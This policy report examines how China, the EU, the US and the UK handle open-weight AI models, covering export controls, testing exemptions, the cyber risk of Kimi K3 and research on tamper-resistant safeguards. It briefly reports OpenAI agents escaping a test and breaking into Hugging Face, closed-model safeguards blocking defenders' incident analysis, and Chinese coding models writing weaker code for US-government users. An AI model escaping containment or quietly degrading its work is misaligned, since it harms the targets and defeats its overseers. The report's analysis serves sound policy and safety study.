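Chinese companies release open-weight models that are far more capable than those from any of these public projects, and many Americans assume the Chinese government is responsible. The Manhattan Institute, for example, attributes China's strength in open-weight AI partly to state subsidies.

In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting chips. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, offers up to 250 million yuan in vouchers a year. The vouchers make it cheaper to develop any model, open or closed. They may have increased the number of good Chinese models, but they give companies little reason to release the weights.

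China's national government encourages openness mostly through official statements and small rewards, such as university credits for students who contribute to open-source projects. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 plan, which predates modern language models. President Xi Jinping repeated the phrase in a speech in July 2026 but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

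Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights, independent of government encouragement. DeepSeek's rise to fame in January 2025 showed other startups that a free model could attract investors and talented staff. American export controls limit the number of advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, which makes it hard to serve millions of users while training the next model. If a company publishes the weights, cloud providers elsewhere can serve those users on their own chips. The export controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese open-weight releases as much as China's own AI policy did.

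Comparing Chinese companies under the same national policy gives some evidence that competition influences open releases. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, argued for years that closed models were better, while Alibaba released many open ones. Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 models only in June 2025, after DeepSeek had taken much of the attention. The government had favored open source for eight years by then, but the competition had changed more recently. Alibaba has also kept some of its largest Qwen models closed without any visible penalty.

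The government could have stopped the releases, as Webster points out, so its tolerance was necessary. It probably also reassured companies that publishing would not get them into trouble. But the evidence that policy caused the releases is weak, and the commercial explanation fits the timing better.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed controls on exporting 23 AI technologies. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) gave the public until 15 November to comment. It also required companies, with immediate effect, to register with the ministry before selling or licensing any of the listed technologies abroad.

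The draft would require an export licence for the weights and other core technology of large models. ChinaTalk reads it as covering any model that has at least 2 trillion weights, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or usage. No Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by late October, but four had passed 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule for models trained on "important data", meaning information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked.

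Open releases would get gentler treatment than most other exports. MOFCOM explained how in a set of answers that the technology site IT Home published in October 2026:

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a paid connection to the developer's servers | No licence needed |
| As weights that are already public | No licence needed |
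| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence, usually granted on declaration |
| On overseas servers that the developer owns | Licence needed; can be automatic |
| On another organization's overseas servers | Licence needed |

An automatic licence is a light burden, but it would give officials a list of planned releases and a chance to intervene. Early experience suggests that officials are not trying to block releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the temporary registration for open release within six days, according to a state-affiliated media account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). ChinaTalk also notes that the exclusion for weights already public gives companies a reason to release large models before the final rules arrive.

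The draft is stricter about cyberattacks and would ban the export of some technology for generating malicious code. Companies seem to have reacted already. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models in November. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, but the proposal may not be the reason. Alibaba had kept flagship models closed before and may want to sell this one.

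As of 20 November the ministries had not decided which technologies to control or which activities companies had to register, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin. If models grow quickly, a threshold that now covers four models could soon cover most of the best Chinese ones. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

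### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The European Union encourages open-weight releases by sparing open developers some paperwork. Under the AI Act, anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public under a free and open-source licence. Foreign developers of such open models also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU.

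Developers of open-weight models still have to follow a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. These duties can be more awkward than the others for a company that does not want to discuss where its data came from.

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a model needs a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and the developer can't charge for it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that limit use to research or exclude very large customers. Meta's Llama licence appears not to qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

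The exemption also does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Apertus, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴, is below that threshold, but the largest Chinese open-weight models exceed it, so their developers have to assess and reduce risks as OpenAI does. The exemption thus mainly helps universities and small companies. It costs European taxpayers almost nothing, but a developer who has spent millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to release its weights just to avoid writing documentation.

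### America's exemption from pre-release tests

On 4 August 2026, White House officials told AI companies that the new voluntary framework for testing frontier models would not apply to open-weight models. News organizations learned this from people who were present or were briefed on it, and their accounts differ on whose models are exempt.

The White House's plan to vet AI models would not apply to open models at all, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described an exemption for models made by American companies, while the Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasized the exemption of Chinese models.

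These accounts are compatible if the framework covers only closed American models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarized the American reporting this way in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It wrote that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, which leaves out open models from both countries. It added that the US government might later review an exempt model if its abilities suddenly improved. The framework's text is unpublished, so outsiders can't check any of this.

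The exemption changes little for Chinese models, because their developers were unlikely to volunteer for an American test and CAISI can test the models anyway. American developers gain more, because they no longer have to wait for the government to examine an open model before they release it. A competitor might release a better model during a month's delay.

Still, the framework is voluntary and few American companies publish frontier weights, so the exemption probably hasn't led to many releases. It is more useful as a sign to developers of the government's attitude. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, expressed the same attitude at a conference in Las Vegas, where he said open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

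### Promised help for small businesses

The AI Action Plan's endorsement of open models required no spending. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) welcomed it as a decision to treat open models as a national security priority. The plan's one task specifically about open models was for NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, to help smaller businesses adopt them. There is no clear public sign that NTIA has done so. The Wilson Center credited the administration with completing or partly carrying out 61 of the plan's 103 recommendations by late August 2026, but could not verify 33 from public information. Its account of the first year does not mention the NTIA task. NTIA may have held private meetings, but any such meetings did not produce guidance that a small manufacturer could find and use, which was presumably the task's purpose.

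American businesses have adopted open-weight models without government help, and many have chosen Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Licensing may be part of the reason. Among the larger releases, 81% of Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American models.

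The institute suggests that the government could also encourage releases, without spending much, by offering companies protection from antitrust law. American AI companies have asked Congress for this protection when they cooperate on security. Congress could grant it only to companies that agree to publish capable models on a regular schedule, once the models have passed independent tests. Unlike the Action Plan, this would give companies something they want in exchange for the weights.

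### Pressure against Chinese open models

While the White House praises American open models, officials have looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese ones. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology. By July 2026 officials were considering public warnings about security and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios. Some officials have also considered restrictions on open-weight models in general, and technology companies have objected strongly.

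Most recently, the US Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a November Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The rule would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen. Airbnb says that most of its AI is American and that it runs the Chinese models only through approved American providers. Two Republican House committee chairmen are separately investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI.

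None of this had become a restriction by the time of the report, and it was unclear whether the disclosure idea had much support. The measures mostly target Chinese models rather than open models in general. But Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open weights, so a startup that stops using them must either use a weaker model or pay for a closed one. American grants have not yet produced a replacement, and Ai2 is building its models for scientists rather than for customer-service agents.

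## Should governments encourage open-weight releases?

Governments have a good case for encouraging open-weight models that are about as capable as those anyone can already download. Such models save users money and give them more control, and they add little to what a criminal can already do. The case is much weaker for a model that is far more capable than existing ones at cyberattacks or biology, because nobody can withdraw it after release and no known safeguard reliably survives modification. Even Anthropic, the best-known holdout from the industry's campaign for open weights, opposes a ban. The main dispute is therefore about the most capable models and whether someone should test them before release.

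### What supporters expect to gain

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, makes the broadest case for encouraging open-weight releases. More than 200 companies and organizations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. They want policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions. They argue that most everyday work doesn't need a frontier model, so organizations should be free to use cheaper ones.

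The savings can be large. When UK AISI tested open and closed models on the same cyber tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it also compared their costs at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

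Openness only partly explains DeepSeek's low prices, since it might have sold a closed model cheaply too. But any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and the Manhattan Institute points out that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. This leaves the developer with little money to train its next model.

Users who download a model can also keep sensitive data on their own machines, and the developer can't change or retire their copy. Researchers can study the model's internals, which some of UK AISI's work on transparency requires.

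Outside the United States and China, supporters often emphasize national independence. Canada's 2026 AI strategy presents open-source AI as an alternative to relying on a few proprietary systems, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). However, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that adopting Chinese models uncritically would exchange one dependency for another. A country that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever the Chinese government decides, but it has no right to the next version. China's draft rules have created this uncertainty for Indian businesses, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

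Nvidia argues that defenders need open models for cybersecurity. In late July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose partners include Microsoft, IBM and the security company CrowdStrike, to develop open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* relies heavily on an incident earlier that month, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

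This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model that no outside company can switch off, but weaker evidence for publishing the most powerful models. Closed developers could approve known security teams in advance, and GLM-5.2 is just as available to future attackers.

American supporters also worry about which country supplies the models. *China Is Winning the Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a November report by two House committees on American companies' use of Chinese models. In August, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how this lead can reinforce itself, as wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users.

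Chinese models may also carry hidden risks. The Manhattan Institute cites a June 2026 test by the defence contractor Booz Allen, in which three out of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. This could be deliberate or a side effect of training, but government buyers have reason to be careful either way. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a back door in any model. Uren found the House report vague about specific security risks and considered long-term dependence the bigger danger.

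Some defenders of open models mainly want the government not to interfere. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says the greatest potential threat to the US lead in AI is policies that impede American open-weight developers. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports a similar plea from the Business Software Alliance. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* objects to the government favouring either open or closed models, an argument against subsidies as well as restrictions.

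### What opponents fear

The developer of a closed model can ban an abusive customer, repair a weak safeguard or shut the model down. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently gives up these options by publishing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove them, so the main concern is a small number of determined attackers. These attackers might also use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

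Foreign rivals benefit from open releases too. In 2024 NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned in a chapter called *Geopolitical Considerations* that other countries could use American weights to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. It also said open weights could help America cooperate with allies and developing countries. The security concern is weaker now that the best open-weight models are Chinese, because an American model of similar quality would give China's army little that it can't get at home.

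In a statement that Anthropic published in late July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether that government publishes its weights does not affect this danger, since the worst model may be one that it trains in secret for its army.

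Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will pursue the wrong goals. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier in this respect because they are hard to monitor and impossible to withdraw. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

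He proposes three other measures for the United States: keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but doubts its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

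Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, replied on his blog, antirez, that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company while its staff test a new model. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in an OpenAI test, supports him. That is a reason to supervise companies' internal tests more closely, but it doesn't make a published model any safer.

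Most of the participants have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026), Jensen Huang promoted several causes in Nvidia's interest, including preserving access to open-source AI, before he resigned as chief executive in November. Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers that many companies use to run open models. OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter didn't commit them to anything, and CNN reports that neither joined Nvidia's alliance.

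Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to protect the closed models it sells from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, but mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, and a ban on Chinese models, which Amodei opposes, would help it more directly. The company's position is not entirely consistent, since Amodei wants tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous, while another Anthropic executive, Guillaume Princen, has said that they carry "more risk by definition", Cybernews reports.

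### The marginal risk of Kimi K3

*Marginal risk* is the extra risk a release creates beyond what existing tools and information make possible. Suppose a criminal gang has broken into one computer at a small company and wants to take over the rest of the network. Before Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the gang could hire a hacker, use ordinary hacking software or download GLM-5.2. Better closed models existed, but their developers could detect the gang and cut it off. The marginal risk of Kimi K3 is whatever it adds to these options.

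The assessment by UK AISI and CAISI suggests that Kimi K3 would add somewhat to what this gang could already do. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In earlier tests, four closed models were the only publicly released ones to complete it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so the gang would not have to modify the model.

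Failed attempts use only the gang's computing time until a defender notices them. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten, and the gang tried it on 20 equally weak networks, the gang could expect to take control of two of them. Most real companies have some defences that the simulated one lacked, so the actual number would probably be lower.

Kimi K3 adds much less for an attacker who wants to break into computers through a well-maintained web browser. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

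Comparing each model only with the last one can make a series of releases look harmless. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by eight percentage points on the browser test. If every release improves only modestly on the last, officials may never see a reason to act, even though the total change over two years is large. They should also compare new models with a fixed starting point, such as what open-weight models could do in 2024. That comparison is less useful for deciding on a single release, because blocking a model does little good when an equally capable one is already public.

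For the same reason, a government can support open-weight models up to about the level of Kimi K3 with little added risk of cyberattacks. But a model that is no more capable and runs on an ordinary laptop could reach many more attackers, and a model that is average at hacking could still be unusually good at biology. The joint assessment covered only cyber capabilities, so it can't rule this out even for Kimi K3.

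### How far behind are open-weight models?

If the best open-weight models are many months behind the best closed ones, defenders have time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. UK AISI measured this delay in July 2026, before it tested Kimi K3. For each of two open-weight models, it looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

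UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. The easiest 18 were for people with technical skills but little security experience, and the hardest eight normally require an expert with over ten years of experience. It also ran the models ten times on the simulated company network.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
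|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with closed models from 4 months earlier | Level with a closed model from just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with a closed model from 5 months earlier | Below a closed model from 7 months earlier |

UK AISI's headline estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its unpublished tests of models from 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. It may also have underestimated both open-weight models, because it did not try to maximise their performance.

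A bigger uncertainty is that these comparisons use closed models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI has seen. If open-weight developers need a year to match those two models, the gap will grow even while open-weight models keep improving. In July, Kimi K3 was still clearly behind the leading closed models.

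Policy has changed more slowly than the models. In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect evidence on their marginal risk and prepare to act if the evidence showed greater risk. This was reasonable when models were poor at hacking. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of cyber tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience in early 2024, and about 50% by late 2025.

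In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that the benefits of publishing "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, as ChinaTalk notes, and began to encourage open models two months later. The word "currently" implied that someone would review this judgment. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the closest thing to the monitoring NTIA recommended, but the government has never said publicly what result would make it reconsider.

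### Can safeguards survive modification?

Choosing between openness and safety would be much easier if developers could build safeguards that users can't remove. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford tested this by training models with about 7 billion weights on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

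The filtered models were far more resistant than models with conventional safeguards to attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not seem to suffer. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so someone who already has the right documents may get some help from them.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the main result. Its researchers took a model trained on unfiltered data and changed only the mathematical form of its weights. With little effort, this reproduced much of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues had attributed to filtering. The filtered models may therefore have withstood the tests partly because of the kind of attack used. If so, a different attack might succeed.

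Other methods also remain unproven. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reviews attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model and finds that they have tended to hide it instead. Researchers are also trying to set mathematical limits on what a model can do, but nobody has shown that this works in a model of frontier size. Amodei describes research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules as promising.

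Developers rarely check how dangerous their models become after modification. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported running such tests before release. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and found that they still did worse than its closed o3 model. A government that funds or buys open-weight models could require similar tests, which would be much easier to meet than a requirement for safeguards that can't be removed.

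### Four compromises

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would give companies antitrust protection in exchange for releasing independently tested models on a schedule. The schedule is the best part of the idea, because a business is more likely to build on an American model if it knows a better one will follow. The institute concedes that the models would have to beat Chinese ones, be safe to publish and not threaten the companies' intellectual property, and that few may meet all three conditions.

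The institute notes that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's 2025 tests. This shows that an open-weight model can be secure for the person using it, but not that it is safe in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm. The evaluation would need to test modified versions of the model to assess that risk. Congress would also have to decide whether a company whose model fails keeps its antitrust protection. If the company keeps that protection, it has little reason to make its next model safer.

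Hedlin argues that America should lead in building safer open-weight models, supported by large public payments and a preference in government purchasing. He also suggests that closed developers sell American open-weight companies the right to train on their models' outputs. The House report recommends a similar national programme with public computing power and shared tests. Both proposals directly address the weakness of American open-weight models. Training on closed models' outputs could also cut the cost of catching up.

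Hedlin's safety argument is less convincing. Criminals will choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so a safer American model won't stop them from using a Chinese one. It could still help if Chinese developers adopted the same safeguards. Hedlin compares sharing safeguards with China to America sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both countries had frontier open-weight models, since both would then be giving something up. But America can't share durable safeguards until somebody has invented them, so the research should come before spending the tens of billions of dollars he proposes for the models.

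Delayed release requires less new science. A company would keep a model closed while it was among the most capable and publish the weights later. By June 2026, four months after Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, and it was about as good as Opus 4.6 at UK AISI's short tasks. Opus 4.6 was still better on the simulated network, so a cautious company would have waited longer than four months to publish its weights. Tying the delay to what other open-weight models can do therefore makes more sense than setting a fixed number of months.

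Delaying a release works best for software flaws, which defenders can repair in weeks or months. It works less well for biology, because people would remain vulnerable to a new virus for much longer. Companies may also refuse to release their old models. The Manhattan Institute says the leading developers keep theirs closed partly because they fear distillation.

The most direct compromise is to test models before release and use the results to decide how openly to release them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on risk assessments. A university model might need no review, while a frontier model with worrying results might at first be released only to approved researchers. Amodei applies the same reasoning to mandatory tests, and he welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models entirely.

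The White House has rejected mandatory tests, and its voluntary tests leave out open-weight models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times. A duty to give testers access before release would not go out of date that fast, though detailed technical rules could.

A more serious problem is that American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. China's draft export controls make global testing somewhat more plausible, because Chinese officials would learn of large open releases in advance and could ask for test results. The Straits Times reports that the commerce ministry justified the draft partly by the risk that criminals or other non-state groups would use AI to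 attack critical infrastructure. American officials have the same worry about Chinese models.

### What would settle the disagreements?

Whether open models help attackers or defenders more is partly a factual question, and the answer may differ between fields. Governments could give two expert teams the same open-weight model and have one attack a realistic network while the other defends it. Repeating the exercise without the model would show which side gained more. Police and insurers could also record which AI models criminals used in real attacks. If open-weight models rarely appear in those records a year after Kimi K3's release, fears about them will look exaggerated, at least for cyberattacks. Nobody should run a full biological version of the exercise, so evidence on biology will have to come from narrower tests.

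The dispute over durable safeguards is easier to resolve. A government could publish a filtered model, with harmless secrets standing in for dangerous knowledge, and offer a prize to anyone who restores the missing knowledge within a set limit on computing. If restoring it takes nearly as much computing as training a new model, the safeguard works. The contest would need a model much larger than those O'Brien and colleagues used, because results from smaller models might not hold at frontier size.

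People also disagree about whether American models could replace Chinese ones. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the House investigators that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. If so, they should switch when an American model that is as good and as cheap appears. Their choices after the next major American release will be better evidence than their statements. If they stay with Chinese models, subsidies for American ones will be hard to justify as a way to compete with China.

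It is also unclear whether American restraint would reduce the risk or just leave the market to China. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released the weights after the joint assessment, which suggests that foreign test results alone won't stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model. The next few large Chinese models will be better evidence. If Chinese companies keep publishing their best weights under the final export rules, a stricter American policy would protect few people. If they start keeping them closed, as Alibaba has with some of its best models, an American release could be the most capable open-weight model, and its marginal risk would be much greater.

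## How do policy analysts judge these commitments?

Most analysts agree that governments have started much of what they promised, and many think the funding is too small, but hardly anyone can show what the work has changed. A published guideline proves that an agency did something. Judging whether it did enough requires a standard to compare it with, and judging whether it made a difference requires evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

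### Has the United States done what it promised?

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution chartered by Congress, made the fullest assessment, checking the AI Action Plan's 103 recommendations against the public record as of 27 August 2026. Agencies had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the centre could not verify the remaining 33.

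The administration can therefore say that it has at least partly carried out 59% of the plan, and a critic can say that it has finished 7%. The first figure would rise to 91% if agencies had at least partly carried out, in secret, all 33 of the recommendations that can't be verified. Some secrecy is natural, because parts of the plan concern the military and the intelligence agencies. But the four categories cover all 103 recommendations, and none is for those that an agency dropped or never began, so these are presumably counted as unverifiable along with the secret ones.

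The Wilson Center counts guidance, requests for information, calls for proposals, task forces and programme announcements as progress. This method favours documents over results. After a year, an agency that published a testing guide nobody reads would have completed its task, while one that needs 13 months to build a good test facility would still be in progress. The centre acknowledges the problem, noting that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation just by issuing a document. It is weaker where progress depends on construction, appropriations or agreement with companies.

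The centre is fairly sympathetic to the administration. It attributes the slow progress on infrastructure mainly to how hard it has become to build things in America. It is also subject to the government it assesses, and President Trump ordered it in March 2025 to shrink to the minimum the law requires. Still, its figures are unflattering, and it is open about what they leave out.

Its account does not rate each recommendation separately. Applying its categories to the 13 recommendations on open models, interpretability and evaluation gives roughly the following results, based on the public record in early December 2026.

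| Recommendation | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Financial market for computing | Not verifiable | No sign of a federal market |
| Company resources for NAIRR | Partly done | 28 private contributors |
| Permanent NAIRR operations | Partly done | NSF has chosen an operator |
| New national AI research plan | In progress | Consultation held, no plan published |
| Help for small firms to adopt open models | Not verifiable | No clear sign of NTIA's meetings |
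| DARPA-led research programme | Completed | AI Forge launched, no announced awards |
| Priority for interpretability in the research plan | In progress | Waiting for the plan |
| Hackathon | Not verifiable | No clear public record |
| Evaluation guidelines for agencies | Partly done | NIST has published a draft on benchmarks |
| Science of measuring AI | Partly done | NIST has published statistical work |
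| Twice-yearly evaluation meetings | Not verifiable | No clear public record |
| Testbeds | Partly done | NSF has funded several |
| NIST consortium | Partly done | Operates on members' own time |

On this reading, agencies have at least partly carried out seven of the 13, or 54%, close to the figure for the whole plan. Several of the ratings are debatable, because the verb chosen in 2025 can affect the score as much as anything an agency did afterwards. AI Forge earns the only "completed" because the White House asked agencies to *launch* a programme, which can be done in a day. The instruction to "support" the science of measurement has no end point, so agencies could never complete it.

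The table also leaves out CAISI's tests of Chinese models, because the White House called for those in other sections of the plan. The Wilson Center treats the tests as some of its strongest evidence of progress on national security.

Analysts disagree on the number of promises, and splitting or merging recommendations changes any percentage based on that number. GovCIO Media & Research's *One Year Later*, a trade-press review, describes more than 90 policy actions and reports that several have become programmes that agencies now use.

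Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, had earlier designed a better tracker for President Biden's 2023 AI order. Its spreadsheet had separate columns for the status according to the White House, the status according to the responsible agency, and the status that outsiders could verify, so readers could see which official claims had no public support. It also had a column for deadlines. The Action Plan sets few deadlines, so it is usually impossible to say that an agency is late. CSET (2025) made a tracker for the Action Plan that lists who must act, who should help and what kind of action the plan calls for. It is useful for finding out whom to ask, but CSET last updated its data on 6 November 2025, less than four months after the plan came out.

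The Wilson Center wants Congress to require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. If the report used Stanford's three columns, it would cost little and would force agencies to say which of the 33 they have dropped.

### Scorecards in Britain and the European Union

In January 2026, the UK government's own *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report said ministers had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions, or 76%. The prime minister's data science team built the public dashboard that displays this figure, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded the result "a solid C" and noted that ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

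Britain's 76% is not comparable with America's 7% or 59%, because British ministers decided for themselves what counted as "met", while an outside body judged the American plan using only public evidence.

The British report is more informative where it gives amounts. UK AISI received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, enough for more than three and a half years at its present £66 million a year. This allows it to hire people for several years, while CAISI has to wait for Congress to approve its funding each year. The government also set aside £11 million for new ways of checking AI products and created a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory.

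The government reports something close to a result in health care, where AI now assists with a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays. It mostly reports activity for UK AISI, such as 30 models tested, ten papers at a leading AI conference and a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*.

The industry body techUK argues in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that the plan's success will depend less on actions completed on paper than on whether businesses and public services use AI at scale. That is a sensible test for most of the plan, though techUK's members would profit from wider AI use. It is the wrong test for an evaluation body, because UK AISI would be doing its job if it found a flaw that persuaded a hospital not to install a system, even though this would reduce AI use.

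The European Union has had the most rigorous review, because its auditors can examine the European Commission's records, not just what it publishes. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that the Commission had raised its spending on AI research between 2018 and 2020 as planned, but had no system for monitoring what the money achieved. The Commission had set targets for total investment without specifying what results the investment should produce, and had not updated the targets since 2018.

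The EU's main target was €20 billion a year from public and private sources. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI investment across the EU came to roughly €257 billion in 2023. By that definition, investment was nearly thirteen times the target in a period when the auditors found the EU falling behind the global leaders, so the target is not much use as a measure of the EU's progress.

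The auditors recommended that the Commission label AI research spending wherever it appears in the budget. The Commission rejected this, according to *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), which the campaign group Open Future wrote for EDRi, a network of digital rights organizations. The study behind that article, Warso and Keseru's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), found that there was still no consistent method for tracking this spending. In Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, AI is spread across many budget lines and has none of its own. To find out how much the EU spends on interpretability, someone would have to read the project descriptions and add up the grants.

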